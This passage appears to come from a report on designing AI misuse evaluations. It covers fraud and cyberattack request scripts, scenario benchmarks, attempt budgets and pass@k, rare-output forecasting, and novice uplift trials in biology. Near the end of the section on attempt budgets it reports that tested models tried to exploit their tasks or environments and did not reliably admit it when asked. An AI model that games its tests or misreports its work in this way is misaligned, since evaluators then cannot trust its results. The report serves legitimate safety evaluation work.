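The spans are in log-odds, so a span of 2.86 means that switching from a criminal to an innocent purpose multiplied the odds of an answer exceeding any given score by about 17. For actor type, the multiplier is about 1.4. The comparison slightly exaggerates the relative effect of model choice, because the best and worst of fourteen models will usually be further apart than the best and worst of two or three options.

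Innocent framing raised scores by an average of 0.86 points on actionability and 1.20 on information access. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, went from 1.25 to 2.03 on actionability. The effect was largest for identity theft, which had the most technical requests. Models refused almost all of these requests when the stated purpose was criminal. An innocent purpose raised the average score from 1.17 to 1.89 on actionability and from 1.25 to 2.39 on information access. Mai and colleagues suggest that models are worse at distinguishing legitimate requests from harmful ones when the subject is social manipulation, so the stated purpose has less effect on their responses.

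Both versions of the script split the fraud into the same twelve requests for the same information and differ only in stated purpose. Mai and colleagues call this factor "decomposition method" and conclude that decomposing a task into innocent-seeming requests gets more help. They never gave a model the whole fraud in one message, so their results can't show whether splitting it helped.

An evaluator could separate the effect of splitting a task from the effect of its purpose by testing both the whole task and the split task, each with a criminal purpose and with an innocent one. Mai and colleagues tested the split task with both purposes. Brown and colleagues compared whole biology questions with split ones, which comes closer to measuring the effect of splitting.

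### Why the attacker's skill barely mattered

Mai and colleagues interpret the small span for actor type as evidence that models respond mainly to the harmful action and little to the skill of the person asking. That may be true, but the span would also be small if the scripts for the three actors were almost the same, because the wording was a model's only information about who was asking. Mai and colleagues share the requests only with verified researchers, so most readers can't check how much the wording varied.

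A fixed script also removes most of the behaviour that distinguishes a skilled attacker from an unskilled one. A meteorologist who got a bad landing forecast would notice and ask for a correction, while a pupil might accept it. In the fraud study, all three actors go through the same stages with requests refined by the same experts, and none of them can react to an answer. The person with few technical skills therefore has much of an expert's plan, and the organised group can't use its members' experience.

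Scoring narrows the differences further, because a draft that needs more work scores three whether or not the attacker could finish it. Two actors could receive identical answers but get very different amounts of uplift if only one of them can fill the gaps. The small span is therefore evidence about what models write for different people, but hardly any evidence about what those people could do with it.

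To check the wording, the researchers could remove the labels from the 216 requests and ask fraud investigators to guess the actor type behind each one. If the investigators were right only a third of the time, the test would not really have varied the attacker. The researchers could also have people of each type write their own requests and see whether the scores spread out.

### What the script left unmeasured

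The requests are fixed in advance, so the simulated attacker asks for more detail even if the model refused the opening question. Mai and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of framing. During development, they found that pairs of requests drew more detail and fewer refusals than single ones. They warn that the scripts represent current criminal methods and may not suit later ones.

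The study also has no group of people searching the web. Experts judged what a search would find, and the autograder applied their judgement. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that a measured comparison would strengthen their conclusions. If the experts underestimated what an ordinary search finds, some of the answers that scored three on information access were no better than a search.

They describe their elicitation as low-effort, so the scores are weak evidence of what a determined specialist could obtain. They found that instructions meant to weaken safeguards made no difference, but they tried only simple ones. The tests also covered only text, although much reported fraud with AI involves fake images and video.

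The researchers also reported no scores by stage, although they built the scripts around six stages. A fraudster who can do everything except produce convincing documents needs help only with falsification, and an average over all twelve requests could be low even if the model gave a very useful answer at that stage. The averages do not show how often a single conversation gave usable help at every stage, which someone with no skills would need.

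Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing to show why the stage matters. Models write fluent phishing emails (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other data), but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An industry group saw attacks climb gradually until March 2023 and then fall sharply, and it attributed the fall to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never the bottleneck, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology.

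### Single requests with checkable answers

Lukošiūtė and Swanda chose ATT&CK techniques and, instead of long scripts, wrote 100 requests for small technical jobs of the kind a programmer might bring to a chat assistant. They paired each neutral request with a short statement of the malicious intent behind it. A program checked whether the answer contained the expected terms, or ran the model's code in an isolated environment to see whether it worked.

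The table gives the share of requests each model agreed to answer, with two older benchmarks for comparison, and the share of neutral requests it answered correctly.

| Model | HarmBench, cyber requests | CyberSecEval 2 | Intent stated | Neutral request | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

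The models rarely refused neutral requests, but they answered only a third to a little over half of them correctly. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected later models to be more accurate.

Compliance was lower here too when the intent was stated, but the effect of intent is harder to isolate than in the fraud study. The neutral requests also included details, such as the operating system and programming language, that the statements of intent lacked.

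The requests cover ATT&CK unevenly. There are 23 for defence evasion and 3 for reconnaissance, but none for initial access or lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others). Lukošiūtė and Swanda favoured techniques that they could describe fully in one message and grade automatically. Initial access is hard to test this way because it depends heavily on the target. A script built from a catalogue can therefore look broad but omit steps that a real attack depends on.

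In *(Work in Progress) Building evaluations for cybersecurity assistance*, Lukošiūtė explains that the two writers of the requests drew on their own habits of asking language models for help. Lukošiūtė finds the results similar to behaviour that OpenAI had reported from real attackers, but concedes that the work of two people is unlikely to be fully representative. Lukošiūtė was also unsure whether a higher score was good or bad, because the same answer can help an attacker or an honest administrator and the test doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

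### Scripts for novice hackers

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, uses a sequence of steps and requires answers that work. "Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's programs. The benchmark's eight tasks come from five ATT&CK tactics, and each task is within reach of a novice with few resources. The researchers split every task into harmless-looking steps, and experts checked that the steps were feasible.

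The researchers tested ten models from mid-2025. The models rarely refused a step, even though they identified the safety concerns when asked about them separately. Most of the models produced complete, working code.

This looks very different from the fraud study, where most answers were refusals or generic information, partly because half of the fraud requests announced a criminal purpose. The fraud scripts also cover a whole crime, including parts that no program can do, while Che and colleagues chose tasks that code could accomplish and steps that experts considered feasible. An evaluator could make models look more or less helpful just by choosing between these designs.

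Che and colleagues also recruited 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with model-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they did better on seven of the eight tasks. In a second, task-by-task analysis, a participant with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outperforming one without it, but the interval of 46% to 72% included 50%, which would mean no difference.

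Among people who worked under both conditions, the weaker performers closed 47% of their gap to the best. Some of that improvement may be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, even without help.

The results may already be out of date for novices with newer tools. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people without a cybersecurity background struggled with a set of hacking exercises even with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. Non-experts who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can now solve all of those exercises in under an hour. People using such an agent no longer work through a task one request at a time, so a script of chat messages doesn't represent what they do.

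### Tasks, paths and campaigns

In *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers, distinguishes three levels that can be used to place these tests on one scale.

| Level | What the model does | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Uses one technique | Putting steps in order and adapting |
| Path | Completes one sequence of steps | Other routes to the goal |
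| Campaign | Carries out a whole simulated attack with several routes and setbacks | Little, but it is hard to build and loses its value if it leaks into training data |

Like Mai and colleagues, Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents, but it turns them into attack trees instead of scripts. An attack tree has the goal at the top and alternative ways of reaching it as branches, with the conditions each one requires. For the balloon class, the goal is to recover the camera. One branch might be following a radio tracker, which requires a receiver, and another might be waiting for a stranger to phone the number on the box. The model has to choose a branch and try another if it fails. Irregular then builds a new computer network for each scenario, with monitoring software and simulated employees who react to what the model does.

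Lukošiūtė and Swanda's requests belong at the task level. The fraud scripts resemble paths, but they don't test planning, one of the abilities that Irregular's path level is supposed to test, because the evaluators have already planned the steps.

A model can score very differently at different levels. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded at about 80% of single tasks in two of three fields but completed no scenario. Irregular attributes this to difficulty in ordering and adapting techniques. The compounding chance of failure over many steps may also explain part of the gap. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each of ten steps right, it will finish all ten only 11% of the time.

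According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the scenarios at the end of 2025. Later models did much better. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eleven scenarios at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor.

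| Average success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks, simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks, evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had little room to improve on single tasks in two of the fields, and its successor made almost no progress on them in the third. But the successor more than doubled the success rate on scenarios. An evaluator who ran only the single tasks would have seen just a modest improvement.

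The scenarios have weaknesses. Irregular keeps them private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. Irregular carried out the GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tests with OpenAI, and the GPT-5.6 Sol test left out the safeguards that ordinary users face. With only ten or eleven scenarios, a single one changes the result considerably.

A scenario also represents a different attacker than a fixed script does. The model receives a goal and does the work itself, so the test measures what an attacker could delegate to it. Irregular argues that a model with these abilities could also guide an unskilled person through an attack. That is plausible, but a person who must understand and carry out each instruction may fail where the model would succeed.

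### Repeatability and realism

A fixed script makes models easier to compare because the attacker doesn't change between tests. If scores on the same 216 requests rise from one model to the next, the cause must be the model, its safeguards or chance. When a person or another model plays the attacker, the requests change with the answers, and a higher score may come from a better attacker. A fixed script is probably the best design for tracking many models over several years, or for isolating one factor, as Mai and colleagues did with stated purpose.

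A fixed script is a poor way to estimate how far a particular criminal would get. It makes a simulated novice too strong, because experts wrote the questions, and a simulated persistent criminal too weak, because the script doesn't allow asking again or correcting a misunderstanding. These errors may not cancel out.

Evaluators can make a script more realistic and keep some of its repeatability by writing several continuations for each request and choosing between them by a fixed rule. For example, if the model responds with a question about the weight of the balloon's payload, the simulated pupil gives the prepared answer of one and a half kilograms instead of moving on to the parachute. A person or an autograder has to classify each of the model's responses before choosing the continuation, so an autograder's mistakes would affect the conversation as well as the score.

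Evaluators can also measure how much usable help the fixed wording misses. For a sample of the conversations, fraud investigators could start from the same opening requests and then ask whatever they liked, within the same limit of twelve. Suppose 5% of answers to the fixed script were ready to use, compared with 15% for the investigators. The evaluators could keep using the cheaper script for every new model, knowing that it misses about two-thirds of the usable help a skilled attacker could get. They would have to repeat the comparison from time to time, because good follow-up questions may draw more help from a newer model than from an older one.

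## Number of attempts, sampling settings and choosing among answers

In that comparison, the script and the investigators would each get twelve requests. If the investigators could restart the conversation a hundred times and keep the best result, they would get more help from the same model, and so would a fraudster who had time to do the same. Evaluators therefore have to decide how many attempts the simulated attacker gets, how much the model's answers vary between attempts, and how the attacker chooses among them.

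### Temperature and reasoning effort

When the software that runs a model picks the next word at random, a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likelier ones. If the model gives word $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software picks that word with probability

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Suppose one word has a probability of 70% and the only alternative has 30%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the likelier word's probability to 84%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 60%. At temperatures close to 0, the software picks the likelier word almost every time.

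A test at a temperature near 0 simulates an attacker who asks once, because further tries would give almost the same answer. Higher temperatures produce more variety but also more mistakes. An attacker who can spot a good answer may gain from that variety, while one who accepts the first answer would do worse. The attacker profile also limits which temperatures are realistic, since people who only type into chat products usually have to accept the company's setting, but anyone who runs a private copy of a model can change it.

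Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much they write. More effort makes each try slower and more expensive. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used high effort in its main tests and allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per model call. This simulates an attacker who pays for the expensive setting.

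### Many tries at one step, one try at many steps

Suppose a single try succeeds with probability $p$, and no try affects any other. All $n$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try succeeds with probability $p = 0.1$, ten tries have a 65% chance of at least one success. Adding steps to a task has the opposite effect. If a task has $s$ steps that must all succeed, each with probability $p$, the chance of finishing is $p^s$, which shrinks as the task gets longer.

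Evaluators can turn repeated tries into a score in several ways, and each suits a different attacker. The average over all runs represents an attacker who tries once and uses whatever answer they get. Extra runs only make that estimate more precise. Pass@k represents an attacker who tries k times and can tell when a try has worked. A majority vote, which scores only the most common answer, represents an attacker who cannot judge an answer but is willing to ask several times and compare.

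Suppose the balloon class needs correct answers to six questions, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time.

| How the pupils choose an answer | Chance of being right at each step | Chance of getting all six right |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 80% | 26% |
| Five tries, pick one at random | 80% | 26% |
| Five tries, majority vote | 94% | 70% |
| Two tries, recognise a right answer | 96% | 78% |
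| Five tries, recognise a right answer | 99.97% | 99.8% |

Pupils who pick at random gain nothing from the four extra tries. On this task, pupils who can recognise a right answer do better with two tries than the voters do with five, and the voters would need seven to overtake them.

Voting works here because the model is usually right. But in the task described at the beginning of the report, the model got the sixth step right only 20% of the time. If its wrong answers all agreed, a vote among five answers would lower the chance of success to 6%, because the wrong answer would usually win. If its wrong answers all differed, two matching right answers would be enough to win, and the chance would rise to more than 26%. Voting also requires answers that an attacker can compare, such as estimates of a volume of helium. Complete launch plans would never match exactly, so an attacker couldn't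 count votes for them.

The timing of the checks also matters. If the pupils only find out whether a plan was right when they launch, they can make five complete plans and launch a balloon for each. Each plan has a 26% chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 78%. These pupils ask for the same thirty answers as pupils who check every step, but their chance of success is about 22 points lower and they pay for up to five balloons.

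Most people check answers imperfectly. If the pupils accept 90% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones, and keep asking until they accept something, about 92% of the answers they accept are right. They then get all six right 62% of the time. Allowing more tries cannot raise that figure, because the pupils stop at the first answer that looks right. They would do better to ask five times and choose the answer by vote.

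When evaluators report pass@k, they use an answer key or a working test environment to find the successful try. They therefore assume that the simulated attacker could also tell which try succeeded, whether or not the attacker's profile includes that ability. This is reasonable for a computer program, which even a novice can run to see whether it works, but much less reasonable for advice that only a specialist could assess.

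### How much it helps to be told

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, measured how much better models perform when they get feedback on whether their answers are right. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The models could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half of the runs, the software marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or gave it a partial score in medicine. In the other half, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A run counted as successful if any submission was right.

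The difference was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Further submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether they were right and 9.3 when they were not. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically convincing effect of feedback on eventual success in the other three benchmarks.

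A likely explanation is that models working on programs can already run them and see the errors. The AI news site The Decoder similarly reports AISI's finding that extra computing helps most where models can verify their own work. This doesn't explain the medical benchmark, where the models had no tools and still gained little from feedback.

Even the 9.3 points may be too high for an attacker who cannot judge the answers, because the researchers credited the best submission in each run. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most in medicine, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model chose among the submissions and recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. An attacker with no expertise might therefore use a second model to help choose among answers, and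 evaluators should count that model among the attacker's tools.

### When one try tells you about the next

The formula for repeated tries gives the wrong result when evaluators apply it to an average over tasks with different success rates. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of all tries on a set of ten tasks. If it has a 10% chance on every task, ten tries at each would solve about 65% of them. But if it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, ten tries at each still solve 10%. Evaluators can avoid this error by calculating pass@k for each task before averaging.

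McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that real failures cluster in this way. They compared one long run with ten short ones that together used the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs, at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
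| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

If the ten short runs on SWE-Bench Pro had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every task, each would have needed a success rate of only 11% to produce the 70.1%. That would be a surprisingly steep drop from the 67.3% of a single long run. The short runs probably kept failing on the same tasks instead. If so, an evaluator who put the success rate from one run into the formula would greatly overestimate what an attacker gains by starting again.

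Newer models also gained less from fresh starts. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although twelve problems are too few to support a firm conclusion. An attacker with a fixed sum to spend may get better results from one long attempt than from ten short ones.

A link between steps can raise the chance of finishing a chain. If the model either understands the balloon class's project and gets all six answers right, or misunderstands it and gets all six wrong, the class succeeds 80% of the time instead of 26%. But one mistake can make later steps harder. Irregular observed that models which do well on single tasks often fail to resolve errors they caused themselves. When that happens, the formula for a chain overestimates the attacker's chances, because it uses success rates from steps that started without earlier mistakes.

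Later attempts can also benefit from earlier ones. RAND saw one model build on progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. Resetting the environment after every attempt removes this advantage, which a real attacker would keep unless the defenders completely repaired the damage.

### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI's test of long cyberattacks shows how these choices affect a published result. A complete attack on The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best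 model, Claude Opus 4.6.

If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would have to succeed at each one 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts. At 80% per step, it would finish fewer than one attempt in a thousand. Raising the per-step rate from 96.3% to 98.4%, about two percentage points, would double the completion rate to 60%.

Pass@k suits this attack better than it suits most tasks, because an attacker can tell whether they have taken over a network. Evaluators usually estimate it by counting combinations of the runs they have. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, 21 contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. Putting the observed 30% success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^5 instead gives 83%, because a rate estimated from a few runs tends to produce a pass@k that is too low. Neither figure is reliable with so few attempts, since a model that succeeds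 in three of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, two equally good models could differ by three or more successes up to about a quarter of the time, so these numbers alone are weak evidence that the newer Mythos was better. Results on a second simulated network are firmer evidence, because the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one never did.

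AISI uses different limits and scores for different purposes.

| Test | Runs per model or task | Token limit per run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks, easier levels | 10 for older models, 5 from GPT-5 onwards | 2.5 million | Average success |
| Short cyber tasks, harder levels | 5 | 50 million | Average success |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | 10 for the three leading models, 5 for some others | 100 million | Average steps and number of completions |
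| McFadyen and colleagues, main benchmarks | 5 with feedback and 5 without | 5 to 30 million | Success if any submission is right |

AISI also tracks progress over time by estimating the longest task, measured in an expert's working time, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 80% on cyber tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes. An 80% threshold suits an attacker who must succeed on the first try. It would exclude Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 attempts, which would interest an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts.

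AISI keeps the low token limit so that it can compare models from different years, and acknowledges that the limit leads it to understate what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without the limit. On the simulated network, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, so even that many tokens were not enough to show the most it could do.

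Allowing more tries also gives a faulty grader more chances to make a mistake. If the grader wrongly passes 5% of failed tries, ten failed tries will include at least one apparent success 40% of the time. A model can also satisfy the grader without performing the task. AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating tried to exploit a task or its environment, and that the models did not reliably report this when asked. Evaluators should therefore read the successful runs, especially when a high pass@k depends on one or two of them.

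### Which budget fits which attacker

Zhang's price list partly answers his question about pass@5 and pass@100. In April 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 cost $3 per million output tokens, so an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost at most $300. A stronger model would usually cost more. An attacker in Zhang's lowest financial tier, with under $1,000, could afford three attempts at $300 each. Five would cost $1,500 and a hundred would cost $30,000, so pass@5 and pass@100 both fall in his second tier of $1,000 to $50,000.

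An attacker can afford fewer attempts at longer tasks. According to The Decoder, AISI found that models used millions of tokens on a task that takes human experts an hour and billions on one that takes them a week. At $3 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $3,000. Someone with $1,000 could therefore make hundreds of attempts at the one-hour task but could not pay for one complete attempt at the one-week task.

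An attacker can also spend money on longer attempts instead of more of them. On cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from $1,000 to $50,000 allows between five and six doublings, and raising it from $50,000 to $1 million allows just over four. So a group with $1 million may have less of an advantage over a group with $50,000 than one would expect from the difference in money, at least within the range AISI tested.

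With enough money, an attacker can run many attempts on a computer at once, but physical work takes time. A gardener who asks a model how to graft an apple tree has to wait until the next season to find out whether the advice was good, so in four months the gardener gets one try, however many questions the subscription allows. Failed attempts also use up materials. The engineering graduate building weather stations could ask about 1,700 questions but could afford parts for only four to six stations. For that profile, evaluators would need a large k for the questions and a k of about five for the finished product.

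Failed cyberattacks may also alert the defenders. The Last Ones has nobody watching the network, no defensive software, and no penalty for a model that sets off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems after someone has given it access to the network.

A defender who reacts would change the value of repeated attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time, and the defenders notice half of the failed attempts and shut the attacker out for good. The total chance of success is then

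$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 46\%$$

even with unlimited attempts. Without defenders, ten independent attempts would give 97%. The example is generous to the attacker, because the defenders never interrupt an attack that would have succeeded.

Some evidence suggests that current models would often alert defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that models' attack activity tends to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another test on simulated networks, reports that AI systems set off decoys and left warning signs, and that results varied between repeated runs. AISI is building networks with active defenders, and RAND also recommends testing against them.

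A criminal who would accept any victim can avoid some of the consequences of a failed attempt by moving to a different network after each one. They could attack ten similar networks and expect about three successes, so the average success rate is the right score. If the attacker wants to break into one particular hospital, the evaluators need to model how that hospital would respond to a failed attempt.

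Developers have described their aims for such budgets only in general terms. In the policies that Zhang collected, OpenAI aims "to approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", and Meta promises to consider attackers' money, computing power, restricted materials and laboratory access. Neither statement specifies how many attempts to allow. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a wide range of budgets instead of choosing one. Readers could then find the score for a poorly resourced attacker at the low end and a well-resourced one at the high end, and see whether the score was still rising at the largest budget tested.

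### Predicting rare outputs from small samples

Evaluators can rarely make as many attempts as all of a model's users combined. If a model gives harmful help in 3% of tries, five test runs will all look safe 86% of the time, while an attacker with a hundred independent tries has a 95% chance of getting harmful help at least once. A company whose model answers millions of requests a day has to worry about much rarer outputs.

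Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict these outputs before any appeared in testing. Their method starts from the fact that a request the model refused may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request, or by computing how likely the model is to write one particular answer.

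When requests have different elicitation probabilities, the formula for repeated tries becomes

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of request $i$. Very small chances can add up. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance, at least one will succeed 63% of the time. A single attacker who makes 1,700 such requests has a chance of only 1.7%, so a risk that is serious for the developer may be negligible for any one attacker.

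Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a small test will probably not include the worst of them. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability grows predictably with the number of requests. Its negative logarithm roughly follows a power law:

$$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose the best of 100 requests succeeds 0.1% of the time and the best of 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a drop of one third. If it drops by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests, the best of 10,000 will succeed 4.6% of the time and the best of 100,000 13% of the time. The researchers fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it.

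To check the forecasts, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safeguards write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of fifty, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of the top ten. A developer should prefer the method that tends to overestimate the danger.

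Most of these results concern the probability of one exact answer, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best request would succeed more than half of the time. Finding the keyword shows that an answer contains some relevant information, but not that its instructions would work.

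The simulated attacker in these experiments writes every request without seeing any answers. A real attacker would notice which requests came closest to working and pursue them, so the worst request might turn up much sooner than the trend predicts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say they did not test what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions after release. The forecasts also count a harmful answer as a success no matter who receives it. When only one answer in 100,000 is correct, the recipient will easily notice it if the rest are refusals, but a novice would have no way of knowing which answer to trust if the rest are plausible mistakes.

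A forecast gives the probability of a rare output but doesn't show the developer what the output would look like. The developer can collect examples by generating answers and keeping the harmful ones, but if one answer in 100,000 is harmful, this takes 100,000 answers per example on average. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares faster methods on harmless stand-ins for unwanted behaviour, such as switching language in the middle of an answer. None of the earlier training methods it tested did better than collecting real examples by repeated sampling and then training a copy of the model to produce more of them.

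## Trials with people in the attacker's role

Evaluators can test whether novices recognise a right answer by recruiting some and giving them a task. In a randomized trial, the organisers randomly choose which volunteers may use the model under test. The rest are the control group, who do the same task without the model to provide a baseline.

If volunteers chose their own group, keener or more skilled people might choose the model, and the organisers would mistake their ability for the model's effect. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and these shrink as the groups grow. Volunteers know whether they have a model, which may make some work harder, but the organisers can keep the graders from knowing. Zhang notes that developers and governments increasingly cite such trials in decisions about releasing models.

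### Five trials

Two trials from February 2026 used models of the same generation and got very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer. (This is not the Zhang who devised the attacker taxonomy.) *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on laboratory work. A few months earlier, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported a much smaller laboratory trial. The last two trials in the table scored only written plans.

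| Trial | Participants | Task and time | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, with models or with the internet only | Eight sets of biology problems at a computer, up to 13 hours for the longest | Mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy of about 5% without models and over 17% with them |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices: 77 with models and the internet, 76 with the internet only | Five laboratory tasks, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added later | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
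| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience, five per group | Getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein, about three days per attempt | OpenAI's o1, from 2024 | First attempt: three of five succeeded with o1, one of five without |
| *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* | 527 non-specialists in three groups | Written attack plans for four kinds of weapon, six hours, with four more for one group | An unnamed pre-release model | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
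| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 people without scientific training: ten with Beam, ten with Kimi K3 | Written plan for reconstructing a virus, five hours | Two models from 2026 | Average scores of 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3 |

### What volunteers lack

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, says that volunteers should resemble the attackers of concern and that an AI company's employees may have more technical skill than many of those attackers. In the computer-based study, ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, while the other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and half of their "novices" came from biological fields.

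None of the participants in these trials wanted to hurt anyone. In the large laboratory trial, they received hourly pay, and 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, which the researchers counted as failures. An attacker with a strong motive might have kept going, and could also have studied at night or asked a friend for help, both of which the trial prohibited. The sessions totaled 156 hours, slightly less than the 170 hours that the weather-station builder would spend over four months.

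Volunteers also have no reason to fear the police. In the laboratory they requested materials from a list, whereas an attacker would have to buy them without arousing suspicion and might give up after a close call. To address this, the 527-person trial gave participants a one-page biography of the attacker, including his motives. A biography may remind participants to think about the police, but it can't make them afraid. Experts on terrorism and organised crime then estimated how likely the authorities were to stop each plan.

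Volunteers are weaker than some attackers because they lack time and motive, but they are also stronger because they have an equipped laboratory and work without fear. These differences affect both the group with the model and the group without it, so they distort the estimate of uplift less than the success rates, unless the model would have been particularly useful for something the trial left out, such as obtaining materials.

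### Novices at a computer

The abstract of the computer-based study gives its main result as 4.16 times the accuracy, and Chan and colleagues repeat this in their review, but the figure is an odds ratio. A 5% chance of a right answer means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%. Novices with models were therefore roughly three and a half times as accurate, which is still a large gain.

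The group with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets of problems. The exception was a long virology exercise, where the control group scored 58% and the group with models 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving all participants the key scientific paper turned a search for the right source into a reading exercise. If they are right, finding sources may account for a good part of the uplift elsewhere. However, they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this exercise hard to interpret.

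Models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices who had models. An automated benchmark can therefore overstate what a novice would get from the same model. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Some participants had found questions from that exam online, which may explain part of their lead.

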